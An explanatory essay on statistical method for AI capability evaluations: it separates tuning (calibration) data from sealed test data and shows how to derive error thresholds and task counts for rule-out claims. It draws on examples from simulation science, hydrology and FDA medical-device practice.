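# Separating calibration from validation in AI capability evaluations, and fixing error thresholds in advance

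## What calibration and validation mean in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation estimates what an AI system can do. Evaluators set the system tasks, decide which attempts succeeded and turn the results into a figure, usually a success rate. AI developers and government institutes use such figures to decide, for instance, how much protection a new model needs before release. The decision changes at a certain level of performance, called the cut-off, and where the figure falls relative to it matters most. The claim that a model's capability lies below the cut-off is called a rule-out claim.

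Evaluators build most of an evaluation themselves. They write the prompts and rewrite them when the model misreads them. They also build the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. If a second model grades the attempts, they edit its instructions until the grades look right. Each of these changes responds to data and makes the evaluation agree better with that data, so the agreement is weak evidence that the evaluation is accurate.

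Suppose a team has 240 tasks and wants to know whether a model's success rate on tasks of this sort is below 20%. The team could try many prompts on all 240 tasks, keep the best one and report its score on those same tasks. Or it could tune the prompt on some of the tasks and measure the success rate on the rest. Both methods might produce the same prompt and even the same percentage, but only the second method measures the success rate on tasks that had no influence on the prompt.

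### Calibration, validation and verification

Engineers and earth scientists faced this problem in computer simulation long before anyone tested a language model, and their terms carry over fairly well. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a US committee's review of simulation practice, separates three activities. Verification determines how accurately a program solves its intended equations. Calibration uses new measurements to infer parameter values that neither theory nor earlier measurement supplies. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model".

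Calibration and validation both compare a model's output with measurements. Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006), in *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*, give a very simple definition of each: calibration adjusts parameters until the model agrees as well as possible with a set of experimental data, while validation uses a comparison with experimental data to quantify belief in the model's predictions. In practice, an analyst who finds a mismatch during calibration has a reason to change the model, but during validation leaves the model alone and reports the mismatch.

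In a capability evaluation, calibration means adjusting any part of the evaluation to fit data, and validation means checking the fitted evaluation against data that was not used in the fitting. Verification is a more basic check that the scaffold's tools work, the grading script runs the tests it should, and the program averages the scores correctly. An evaluation can pass all these checks and still badly mismeasure the model's capability.

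*CALIPER* (2026), which describes a method for fitting simulators of computer networks, argues for separate data because a low error on the calibration data shows only that the chosen settings explain those observations. The method holds back a validation set that shares no observations with the calibration set. For each validation observation, the analyst divides the gap between predicted and measured completion time by the measured time, then reports both the mean and the spread of these errors. Network bandwidth does not count as a second check because it is calculated from the same completion times. Similarly, an evaluator who reports a success rate and the number of tasks solved from the same set of attempts has made only one check.

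The National Research Council says an analyst must also name the quantity of interest first, because a simulation may leave far more uncertainty about the maximum stress in a structure than about the average stress. Likewise, an evaluation can soundly measure how often a model succeeds on the first attempt without measuring how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

### Other meanings of the same words

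"Calibration" also often means the accuracy of stated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she rates at 70% happen. *RankCert* (2026), a study of whether simulated students can help people choose an AI tutor, uses both senses of the word. The researchers calibrated their simulators, in the fitting sense, to records of real students' answers. They then scored the simulators partly by expected calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and found values between about 0.009 and 0.021. A low value doesn't prove that a simulator is good, because one that predicts the average rate of correct answers for every student will score well but can't tell one student from another. The fitting sense is what matters for designing an evaluation.

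"Validation" is the more confusing term. Machine learning researchers commonly fit a model's weights on a training set, use a "validation set" to choose among settings or decide when to stop training, and measure the outcome on a test set. Choosing among settings is also a form of fitting, so if a team tries twenty prompts on its "validation set" and keeps the best one, a simulation scientist would call those tasks calibration data. "Development set" is a safer name for the tasks evaluators may tune on, and "test set" for the tasks they hold back for the final measurement.

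Whether data count as calibration or validation data depends on how researchers use them. *RankCert* divided learners into a training group of 3,533, a "validation" group of 760 and a test group of 707, with no learner in two groups. To count as adequate, a simulator had to predict the validation group's answers well enough, and all five simulators did so before anyone looked at the test results. If one had failed and the researchers had then refitted it, the validation group's answers would have become calibration data, whatever their label.

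### The parts that evaluators fit

At least five parts of a capability evaluation can be fitted to data. They need different checks, because a new task that fairly tests the prompt may not test the grader.

| Part that evaluators fit | Data they fit it to | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation: the prompts, tools, extra computation or further training that bring out the model's full ability | Scores on development tasks | Run the finished set-up, unchanged, on the test set |
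| Grader: the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded | Attempts that people have already labelled as successes or failures | Compare its verdicts with new human labels on attempts that nobody used to adjust it |
| Measurement scale: for example, a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model | Results of earlier models on the tasks | Predict the results of models and tasks left out of the fit |
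| Forecast: a trend in capability over time | Scores and release dates of past models | Compare it with models released after the forecasters fixed it |
| Mapping from score to risk level | Expert judgement, past incidents, studies of people working with a model | Measure real-world performance in a new study and see whether the mapping predicted it |

These parts also affect one another. If evaluators tune prompts against a lenient grader, they will tend to keep prompts that produce bad answers the grader accepts, and the development score will rise with no gain in ability. Simulation scientists face the same problem with models built in layers. The National Research Council advises calibrating each parameter at the lowest level that supplies the necessary data, because higher levels introduce confounding factors. An evaluator following this advice would finalize the grader first, using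 labelled attempts, and never adjust it to make the final success rate look plausible.

The last row is the weakest. Evaluators can write more tasks and label more attempts, but they can't stage the disasters that the higher risk levels describe. They have to use a substitute check instead, such as a controlled study of whether people with the model's help complete a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. Someone then has to argue that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

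### Why fitted data flatter the fit

Linear regression shows the size of the effect exactly. Suppose an analyst has *n* measurements. Each is a true value plus random noise with variance *s*², and the true values follow a linear formula with *d* unknown coefficients. The analyst estimates the coefficients by least squares, which means picking the values that make the total squared error on these *n* points as small as possible. The expected squared error per point is then

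- *s*²(1 − *d*/*n*) on the points used for the fit;
- *s*²(1 + *d*/*n*) on new measurements at the same inputs.

To see why, treat the noise as an arrow in *n* dimensions, with an expected squared length of *s*² in each direction. A formula with *d* free coefficients can match the noise in only *d* of those directions. The fit therefore absorbs *ds*² of the noise as though it were signal, and the remaining squared errors add up to (*n* − *d*)*s*². New measurements bring new noise, *ns*² in all, and the fit has absorbed none of it. The *ds*² absorbed earlier is now an error in the predictions, so the total becomes (*n* + *d*)*s*². Dividing both totals by *n* gives the two formulas.

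With *d* = 5, *n* = 50 and *s*² = 1, the fitted formula has an expected error of 0.9 on its own data and 1.1 on new data. The true coefficients would give an expected error of 1, all of it noise, so the fitted formula looks better than the true one on its own data but does worse on new data. The gap widens with more coefficients and narrows with more data. With 50 coefficients and 50 points, the expected errors are 0 and 2. With five coefficients and 500 points, they are 0.99 and 1.01.

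The formula does not transfer to elicitation, because a prompt has no countable *d*, but the bias runs in the same direction. When a team keeps the best of many prompts, that prompt's score on the development tasks partly reflects luck and will tend to overstate the success rate on new tasks. Evaluators also make choices that never appear as parameters, such as dropping a task that seems broken or giving the model one more tool after a disappointing run. If they make these choices after looking at the scores, the choices use up data just as fitted coefficients do.

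### When the form of the model is wrong

In the regression above, the true relation was linear and only the coefficients were unknown. If the relation is curved, even the best linear formula misses the true values by some average squared amount, *b*, which adds to the expected error on both the fitted and the new data. If *b* is 0.5, the errors in the example rise from 0.9 and 1.1 to 1.4 and 1.6. If the analyst then collects 5,000 points, spread over the same inputs in the same way, the errors become 1.499 and 1.501. The two errors are now almost equal, but each still includes the 0.5 that comes from using a linear formula.

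Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, built their method around this distinction. In a simplified form, their account of a measurement is

measurement = η(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + *e*

Here η is the output of the computer program under conditions *x*, θ is the set of parameters that calibration estimates, and *e* is measurement error. The term δ, called model inadequacy, is the difference between the true average value of the real process and the program's output when its parameters have their true values. More data reduce the uncertainty about θ, but the inadequacy remains until somebody changes the model or corrects for it.

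Ordinary practice ignores both uncertainty about the parameters and error in the model itself. In a passage quoted in uq4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, Kennedy and O'Hagan object to "plug-in" prediction, in which the analyst finds the best-fitting parameter values and then treats them as known. Swiler and Trucano, in *Calibration Under Uncertainty*, similarly object that least-squares calibration treats the model as a true description of reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead carry the remaining uncertainty about θ into every prediction and try to correct for the model inadequacy that the data reveal. They tried the method on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk, in Russia. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what a parameter's "true value" means if no setting of the parameters makes the program right. A fitted parameter can move away from any sensible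 physical value to compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model, which improves predictions where there are data but may make them worse where there are none.

Capability evaluations have their own version of δ. If a model writes code well but plans laboratory work badly, a scale that gives each model a single ability score has the wrong form. Running every task a hundred times will make the score more precise but won't fix that error. Or suppose all 240 tasks in the invented case were short exercises, but the worry was about projects that take weeks. A test set drawn from the 240 would reveal a prompt that the team had tuned too closely to its development tasks, but it couldn't show that the model performs differently on long projects, because it contains none.

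Simulation scientists call prediction interpolation when conditions resemble those already observed, and extrapolation, which is harder, when they do not. The National Research Council warns that the two are hard to tell apart. When a problem has many parameters, virtually any new case lies outside the region enclosed by existing observations. Hydrologists address this difficulty with graded tests, such as those of Vít Klemeš, which hold back data that differ from the fitted data in a chosen way.

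### Whether validation is possible at all

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They had in mind models used in policy, particularly those US agencies were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A proof in logic is closed because its symbols have fixed meanings and nothing from outside can interfere, whereas a groundwater model is open because its inputs are never fully known and even its measurements rest on assumptions. If such a model fails a test, the modeller often cannot tell whether the main idea or a supporting assumption is wrong. Success is also hard to interpret, because different models can produce the same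 output and two errors can cancel out undetected. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction succeeded is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it must be raining because someone who promised to stay at home if it rained is at home, when they may also stay at home on a sunny day.

In their view, models can only be confirmed, and confirmation is always partial and a matter of degree. They criticised just as strongly the practice of splitting data into one part for calibration and another for "verification". The second comparison is usually unsatisfactory, so the modellers make further adjustments, and the second step becomes "merely a part of the calibration". They also cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with later events, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

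The objection applies fully to rule-out claims. A model that lacks an ability will score below 20%, but poor prompts, a broken tool or an overly strict grader could produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Mistakes might also cancel out, with weak elicitation and a lenient grader together giving a believable number.

Rykiel (1996) found ecologists split over validation, with some calling it essential and others calling it impossible. The usual reply accepts that a model can't be proven true but disputes that validation means proving it true. Validating a model in the National Research Council's sense means claiming that its errors are small enough for a stated use, and the use determines how small that is. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* makes a philosophical argument that, because many models are deliberate idealizations, a theory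 about how evidence confirms truths is a poor guide to judging them.

This reply seems right for the narrowest claims in an evaluation. Random sampling can estimate, with a known margin of error, how often a given model with a given scaffold and a reliable grader succeeds on a defined population of tasks, without a true theory of the model's inner workings. The reply is weaker for claims about what the model could do with better elicitation, and weaker still for claims about what harm it could cause. The language of partial confirmation fits those claims better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses a simulated world of AI evaluation to study how benchmarks should hold back tasks, is a good example of restraint. It ranks its own evidence below the best kind, prediction of new real-world data, because no real alternative ecosystem exists for comparison.

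The hydrologist C. F. Tsang proposed validating models only for a particular process, site or range of use, and conceded that modellers might need to relax a performance criterion that the available data could never meet. Oreskes and colleagues responded by asking, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?" If evaluators can change a standard after seeing the results, they will usually move it towards whatever the model achieved. Tying validation to a stated use therefore helps only if they also fix an error threshold, the largest error they will accept, in advance.

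## Choosing acceptable errors before building the evaluation

To fix an error threshold in advance, evaluators need to know what decision the result will inform. They start by stating that decision, the quantity they will measure and the cut-off. Then they weigh the two ways of getting the decision wrong, set error thresholds accordingly, and calculate how many tasks those thresholds require. If they don't have that many tasks, they may have to revise the thresholds. This does no harm as long as the model hasn't attempted any of the test tasks.

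### The decision, the quantity and the cut-off

Suppose the team with 240 tasks works for a developer that will release its model with ordinary safeguards if the success rate is below 20%, and with stricter ones otherwise. The success rate is how often the model, with its final prompt and scaffold, succeeds on its first attempt at tasks of this kind.

The question "Is the model safe?" would be too vague to start from. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) webinar on the agency's guidance, a senior scientist gives device makers similar advice about computer simulations. He advises against asking whether a device is safe. For a metal implant, he suggests asking whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that its makers anticipate.

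AI developers usually start by describing a capability in words. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone has to turn such a description into a number, and what that number measures depends on the test. A "bottleneck assessment" tests a skill that experts believe stands between novices and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. Its cut-off could be the success rate at which the experts think the skill would no longer be an obstacle. In a "threat simulation", one group of novices works through a simulated attack with the model and another without it, and the number is the difference between their success rates.

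The 20% in the running example is a judgement of this kind. If it is wrong, none of the calculations below will correct it.

### Weighing false reassurance against false alarm

A rule-out claim can go wrong in two ways. False reassurance means concluding that a model is below the cut-off when it is not, so a capable model is released with too little protection. False alarm means failing to conclude that a model is below the cut-off when it is, so the developer adds safeguards the model didn't need or delays release to do more testing. With a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, evaluators can make one error less common only by making the other more common. If they lower the number of tasks a model can pass and still be cleared, they will clear fewer dangerous models but hold back more harmless ones.

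The right balance depends on what each error costs. Write *q* for the probability, given everything the evaluators know, that the model is at or above the cut-off. Claiming that it is below costs C(reassurance) with probability *q*. Declining to make the claim costs C(alarm) with probability 1 − *q*. The claim has the lower expected cost when

*q* × C(reassurance) < (1 − *q*) × C(alarm),

which rearranges to

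*q* < C(alarm) / (C(alarm) + C(reassurance)).

If the two errors are equally bad, evaluators should make the claim whenever it is more likely true than false. If false reassurance is 19 times as bad as the other error, they should make the claim only when the probability that it is false is at most 1/20, or 5%.

C(reassurance) should be the average extra harm when a capable model gets ordinary safeguards. Using the full cost of a disaster would overstate it, because most such models may never cause one. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the missing safeguards would have prevented a disaster costing $19 billion. C(reassurance) is then $19 million, and if a false alarm costs $1 million in delays, the ratio is 19.

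### From costs to error thresholds

Evaluators can't know *q* before they have results, but they can design a procedure that rarely clears a model whose true success rate is at the cut-off. In the running example, they accept at most a 5% chance of this false reassurance. They also want an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 10%, which limits the chance of a false alarm for that model to 20%. Statisticians call the 80% figure the power of the test.

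The 5% here is a different quantity from the 5% in the cost rule. Imagine 100 models, each with a true rate of either 20% or 10%. If 50 of them are at 20%, the procedure wrongly clears 2.5 of those 50 on average and rightly clears 40 of the others, so about 6% of the cleared models are at the cut-off. If 90 are at 20%, it wrongly clears 4.5 and rightly clears 8, and the share at the cut-off rises to 36%. A cleared model therefore deserves much less trust in the second case, even though the procedure is the same.

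The two figures nearly agree in the special case where evaluators begin by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the true rate exceeds 20%, after *k* successes in *n* tasks, then equals the chance that a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would score *k* or fewer in *n* + 1 tasks. In this case, a test with a 5% false reassurance rate comes close to applying the cost rule. Evaluators with good reason for suspicion, such as a predecessor model that scored 19%, should set a stricter threshold.

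### How many tasks the thresholds require

If a model's true success rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, its observed rate on *n* tasks varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 0.4/√*n* at a true rate of 20% and 0.3/√*n* at 10%. The evaluators need a pass line, *c*, that meets both requirements. When *n* is fairly large, the observed rate approximately follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. Only 5% of that curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre, and 80% of it lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the centre. So

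- *c* = 0.20 − 1.645 × 0.4/√*n*, to limit false reassurance to 5%;
- *c* = 0.10 + 0.842 × 0.3/√*n*, to clear a 10% model 80% of the time.

Setting the two equal gives 0.10 = 0.911/√*n*, so √*n* is about 9.1 and *n* is 83. The pass line falls at 12.8%, which on 83 tasks means at most 10 successes. Under the exact binomial distribution, a model at 20% has a 4.1% chance of scoring 10 or fewer, and a model at 10% has a 79.5% chance, so the approximation is good enough.

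Evaluators can state the same rule using a confidence bound, by claiming "below 20%" only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is below 20%. The bound is the true success rate at which a score this low would occur only 5% of the time. For 10 successes in 83, the bound is about 19.6%, which supports the claim, but 11 successes would not. An observed rate of 15% would therefore not support the claim, even though it is below 20%.

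Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, apply a mirror image of this rule to a diagnostic system. They set a target in advance that at least 95% of the diagnoses accepted without a doctor's review must be right. The system may work alone only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on that share meets the target. On 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, the cheapest version was right in 96.67% of the diagnoses it accepted, but given the number of cases, the lower bound fell below 95%. The protocol therefore moved to a version that repeats each consultation five times. If that version also falls short, doctors review every case.

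The calculation so far assumed independent tasks, but the tasks in the running example come in families of four similar tasks, and a model that solves one member of a family is more likely to solve the others. If each result has variance *v* and any two results in a family have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of a family's total is 4*v* for the four tasks plus 12 × 0.3*v* for the twelve ordered pairs. This comes to 4*v*(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 1.9 times the variance for four independent tasks. The evaluators therefore need 83 × 1.9 tasks, which rounds up to 158, and they use 160 to make forty whole families. The effective sample size is about 84, meaning that the 160 tasks provide about as much information as 84 independent ones.

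If the evaluators ignored the families and analysed the 160 results as independent, they would set the pass line too high, at 14.8%, and the chance of false reassurance for a model at 20% would be nearly 12% instead of 5%. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of problem in AI that analyses videos of operations. Frames from one operation resemble one another, and the paper's experiments showed that ignoring this resemblance can understate uncertainty and change which algorithm ranks first.

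The evaluators have to guess the correlation until they have data, but they can estimate it roughly from development tasks. If it were 0.5, the multiplier would be 2.5 and they would need 208 tasks. If they had only 160 and adjusted the pass line properly, their chance of clearing a 10% model would fall to about 68%.

Stricter error thresholds also quickly increase the number of tasks needed. All the rows below keep the 80% chance of clearing a model at 10%. The cost ratios come from using the false reassurance rate as the limit in the cost rule.

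| Accepted false reassurance | Implied C(reassurance) / C(alarm) | Independent tasks | Tasks in families of four, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 59 | 113 |
| 5% | 19 | 83 | 158 |
| 1% | 99 | 140 | 266 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 222 | 422 |

At 1%, the team would need more than its 240 tasks, even before setting any aside for development. The gap between the cut-off and the model that evaluators hope to clear affects the number of tasks needed even more. With the same 5% and 80% targets, clearing a model at 15% instead of 10% would take 368 independent tasks, while clearing one at 5% would take only 32. With the planned 83 tasks, a model at 15% would pass little more than a quarter of the time. False alarms are therefore common for models just under the cut-off, and the developer should know this before the test begins.

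### What zero successes can show

Dangerous-capability tests sometimes end with no successes. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails all *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05. For small *p*, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero successes in 83 tasks gives an upper bound of about 3.5%, and zero successes in the 160 related tasks gives roughly 3/84, or 3.6%. Showing that a rate is below 1% requires about 300 independent failures with no successes, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

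By this arithmetic, 14 independent tasks could support the claim "below 20%", because a model at 20% would fail all of them only 4.4% of the time. But a model at 10% would fail all 14 only 23% of the time, so the test would hold back most of the models evaluators hoped to clear. It suits cases where evaluators expect the model to fail nearly every task. If the model fails all the tasks, evaluators can't estimate the correlation within families from the results, so they need another source for that figure.

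Cheap tests of this kind are useful at the start of an assessment. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) proposes beginning with simple tests and moving to more realistic and expensive ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk. One of its examples, HonestCyberEval, directs the model to segments of code that contain planted weaknesses. A model that can't exploit them even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success on the test shows little because the model was given so much help. Each added stage is another chance to clear the model wrongly. If two stages each carry a 5% chance of false reassurance, the total can approach 10%, so evaluators who want 5% overall have to divide that 5% between the stages in advance.

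### How medical-device practice ties accuracy to consequences

Engineers who simulate medical devices have a standard for deciding how credible a simulation needs to be. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and known as V&V 40, says a simulation's credibility should match how much a decision relies on it and what follows if the decision is wrong. Engineers rate these two factors, called "model influence" and "decision consequence", and combine them into a level of model risk. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* illustrates this with a five-by-five grid and describes the resulting risk level as only semi-quantitative.

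The risk level then determines how rigorous each check must be. In the webinar's example, engineers choose whether to compare the simulation with one physical sample, several, or a statistically relevant number. A medium risk could justify using several. Six of the nine steps in the FDA scheme come before any of the evidence. Companies define the question and the risk, plan the checks, and explain why those checks would be enough. They can then take the plan to the agency for comment.

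None of this produces a number for the acceptable error. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* points out that V&V 40 offers no mechanism for deciding when a difference between simulation and experiment is acceptable. The agency fills the gap for one class of cases in FDA's *A “Threshold-based” Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2024). The method needs a known safety threshold, such as the shear stress at which a blood pump starts to destroy red blood cells, and it compares two distances:

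- *E* = |simulated value − measured value|
- Ω = |safety threshold − simulated value|

The simulation passes if the error *E* is smaller than the margin Ω and their confidence intervals do not overlap. When *E* is smaller than Ω, the measured and simulated values must be on the same side of the threshold, so both lead to the same verdict on safety. Suppose the threshold is 100. A simulation that predicts 60 when the measurement is 75 has an error of 15 and a margin of 40, so it passes if the uncertainties are small. One that predicts 92 when the measurement is 82 has a smaller error, 10, but fails because its margin is only 8.

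The same reasoning helps with a capability evaluation. If a model scores 3%, a grading error of five percentage points won't change the decision, but at 17% it could. Evaluators can fix the formula for acceptable error in advance, even though the amount it allows depends on the result. FDA concedes that an inaccurate simulation can pass because its errors are harmless in that case, and that the method is only as good as the safety threshold.

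Regulators do set numerical thresholds for finished devices. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers sensors that measure glucose continuously and may control an insulin pump. The rule requires their readings to be compared with laboratory blood tests. For each accuracy requirement in the table, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of adult readings that meet it must exceed the percentage given.

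| Sensor reading | Share within 15 of the blood value | Share within 40 of the blood value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL (error in mg/dL) | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (error in per cent) | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL (error in per cent) | 80% | 99% |

The rule allows small errors to be fairly common but requires large ones to be rare. It bans any reading below 70 when the blood value is above 180, and any reading above 180 when the blood value is below 70, because a patient who trusted such a reading might take the opposite of the right treatment. Showing a lower bound above 99% takes a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule, even a sensor with no large errors would need about 300 independent readings in that range. The order identifies wrong treatment as the danger but doesn't explain why that danger requires 85% rather than 80%.

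A trial of software that detects diabetic eye disease set separate standards for missed cases and false alarms. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the minimums, fixed in advance, were 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the software catches, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the FDA authorized it. But the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the software would have failed if the lower bound had to reach 85%, as under a rule like the one for glucose sensors. Evaluators therefore have to specify in advance whether the estimate or its confidence bound must meet the minimum.

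### When nobody can measure the harm

The general principle of V&V 40 applies readily to AI. A test needs lower error rates if its result alone determines whether a model gets strict safeguards than if evaluators also consider expert red-teaming and a study of novices. Evaluators can also rank consequences, at least roughly, and require more tasks when the worst outcome is mass death than when it is petty fraud.

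The numbers don't transfer well to AI evaluations, because evaluators can't stage attacks to find out where the cut-off belongs, whereas engineers can stress blood in a laboratory and see when the cells break. FDA limits its threshold method to uses with a well-accepted safety or performance criterion, and the 20% cut-off would not qualify. Mougan and colleagues, who wrote after workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, say that determining the minimum information a suitable evaluation must provide is an unsolved research problem. They expect the choice to keep requiring value judgements.

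It also matters who judges the risk. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, contrasts V&V 40 with a NASA standard that prescribes a level of checking for each level of risk. The V&V 40 committee left each organization to determine its own risk. In medicine, a regulator then reviews the result, though according to the FDA webinar, a company that misses some of its planned goals may still be able to argue that the results are sufficient. An AI developer that rates its own risk bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while the public bears much of the harm from false reassurance. The developer will therefore tend to underestimate the harm of false reassurance relative to that of a false alarm. Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is acceptable. Here, the best available answer is probably an outside reviewer who sees the developer's estimate of relative harm before the results.

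### The case against fixed error rates

Critics can fairly say that 5% is used out of habit. Nothing in statistics favours it over 3% or 8%, and the FDA's threshold method and glucose rule both use 95% bounds without deriving that level from harm to patients. Deriving 5% from the cost rule requires two costs that nobody knows, and guessing a ratio of 19 makes the figure look more precise than it is. A fixed cutoff also gives nearly identical results opposite verdicts. With the approximation used above, 20 successes on the 160 tasks would pass and 21 would fail. On this view, evaluators should publish the estimate with its uncertainty and leave the decision to the people responsible for it.

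The objection to the number is right, but without one, whoever decides to release the model will still accept some risk of false reassurance, and will choose how much after seeing which choice lets the release go ahead. Using the cost rule in reverse also helps. People who can't say exactly how bad a disaster would be may still be able to tell whether it is more than nine times as bad as a delayed release, or more than 99 times. If every ratio they find believable leads to the same decision, they don't need to agree on one. Otherwise, they know which disagreement to settle before the test. A choice between two sets of safeguards needs a sharp line somewhere, but evaluators can publish the full result next to the verdict.

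The objection is strongest when the harm could be enormous. If false reassurance would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluators could accept only about a one-in-a-million chance of it. Errors in the grader or the choice of tasks would far outweigh a probability that small, however many tasks they ran. In V&V 40's terms, they would then have to reduce the test's influence on the decision, for example by keeping some of the stricter safeguards even after a pass, which would also reduce the harm if the pass were wrong.

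## Dividing the tasks and keeping the test set sealed

The team's error thresholds require 160 test tasks in forty whole families. That leaves twenty families, or 80 tasks, for development. The team should draw the twenty families at random before running any model on them, so that nobody can choose which set the awkward tasks go into.

### Why families have to stay together

Suppose the team had shuffled the 240 tasks individually instead. The four tasks in a family might ask the model to exploit the same software flaw in four slightly different programs. Each test task has three siblings, and the chance that all three also landed in the test set is 159/239 × 158/238 × 157/237, or about 29%. On average, 113 of the 160 test tasks would have a near-duplicate among the tasks the team tuned on. If an evaluator adds a hint about the flaw to the prompt after a failed development run, the hint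 will raise the test score too.

Suppose the finished set-up succeeds on 25% of tasks from families the team has tuned on, but on only 12% of those from families it has never seen. A random split by task would give an average score of about 21%. The team would probably refuse to clear a model whose success rate on new families is well below the cut-off.

A leak in the grader's data can cause false reassurance instead of a false alarm. Suppose the grader misses 2% of real successes in the task families evaluators adjusted it on and 20% in all others. A check on randomly split attempts would estimate the miss rate at about 7%. On new families, a model that really succeeds 24% of the time would score about 19%.

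Splitting by family makes the score less precise. A random split spreads families across both sets, so the 160 test tasks resemble one another less and are worth about 100 independent tasks instead of 84. But the extra precision doesn't help if the score is inflated.

A search for similar wording catches copied tasks but can miss differently worded tasks that can be solved with the same trick. To group tasks into families, evaluators should also look for a shared template, source document, code repository or method of solution, and ask the task writers which tasks are related. If they are unsure whether two tasks are related, they should put them in the same family.

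### What each split can support

Evaluators can also keep larger units whole. As the test tasks become less like the development tasks, a good result supports a broader claim.

| Split by | How the test tasks differ from the development tasks | What the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Only in detail, because siblings fall on both sides | An estimate for more tasks from the same families |
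| Family | New problems from the same writers and fields | An estimate for new problems of the kinds these writers produce |
| Source | New writers, organisations or datasets | A claim that the result does not depend on one source's habits |
| Date | Written after a chosen day | A claim that the set-up still works on later tasks; if the day falls after the model's training, leaked test content is also less likely |
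| Domain | A different field, such as cryptography instead of web security | A claim that the set-up works in a field where nobody tuned it |

Broader claims need more data. Suppose six people each wrote ten of the sixty families, and the team tunes on two writers' tasks and tests on the other four's. The test set still has 160 tasks, but tasks by the same writer probably share some quirks. If tasks from different families by the same writer have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance multiplier rises from 1.9 to 3.7, and the effective sample size for a claim about new writers falls from 84 to 43, about half of what the error thresholds require. The team can still report the result, but it would need more writers before using the test to clear a model.

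### Klemeš's graded tests

Hydrologists have had an ordered set of tests like these for forty years. Their models calculate a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment (the area that drains into it), using parameters fitted to past records. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) proposed harder tests for models intended for harder jobs. *Technical Note* (Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues, 2021) lists the four levels. The AI versions below are one way to translate them, with field of work replacing place and task length replacing climate.

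| Klemeš's test | In hydrology | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Fit on one part of a river's record and test on another | Tune on some families and test on others from the same field |
| Proxy-basin | Fit on one catchment and test on its neighbour | Tune on web security and test on cryptography |
| Differential split-sample | Fit on wet years and test on dry ones | Tune on tasks that take an expert minutes and test on tasks that take hours |
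| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Fit on one catchment's wet years and test on its neighbour's dry years | Tune on short web security tasks and test on long cryptography tasks |

An ordinary split can miss a serious fault if the calibration and test data come from similar conditions, such as periods with similar rainfall. In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) fitted three models to ten-year periods in the records of 216 Australian catchments, then tested each fit on all the ten-year periods that did not overlap with it. Models fitted in a wetter period overestimated the flow in a drier one, and models fitted in a drier period underestimated it in a wetter one.

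They tried every combination partly because a simple wet-and-dry test requires the hydrologist to know beforehand that rainfall is the condition that matters. Evaluators could run a similar search within their development set, grouping tasks by length, language or required tools. If one difference hurts performance badly, evaluators can build it into the sealed test.

For models that are too slow or expensive to refit many times, Nicolle and colleagues propose a check that needs only one run over a record of at least 20 years. They calculate the model's error for each year and see whether it rises or falls with temperature or rainfall. On 21 French catchments, the trends were similar to those from the exhaustive method. An evaluator could similarly plot a grader's errors against the length of the attempts it grades. If the errors grow with length, the evaluator should not trust the grader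 on attempts longer than any in the plot.

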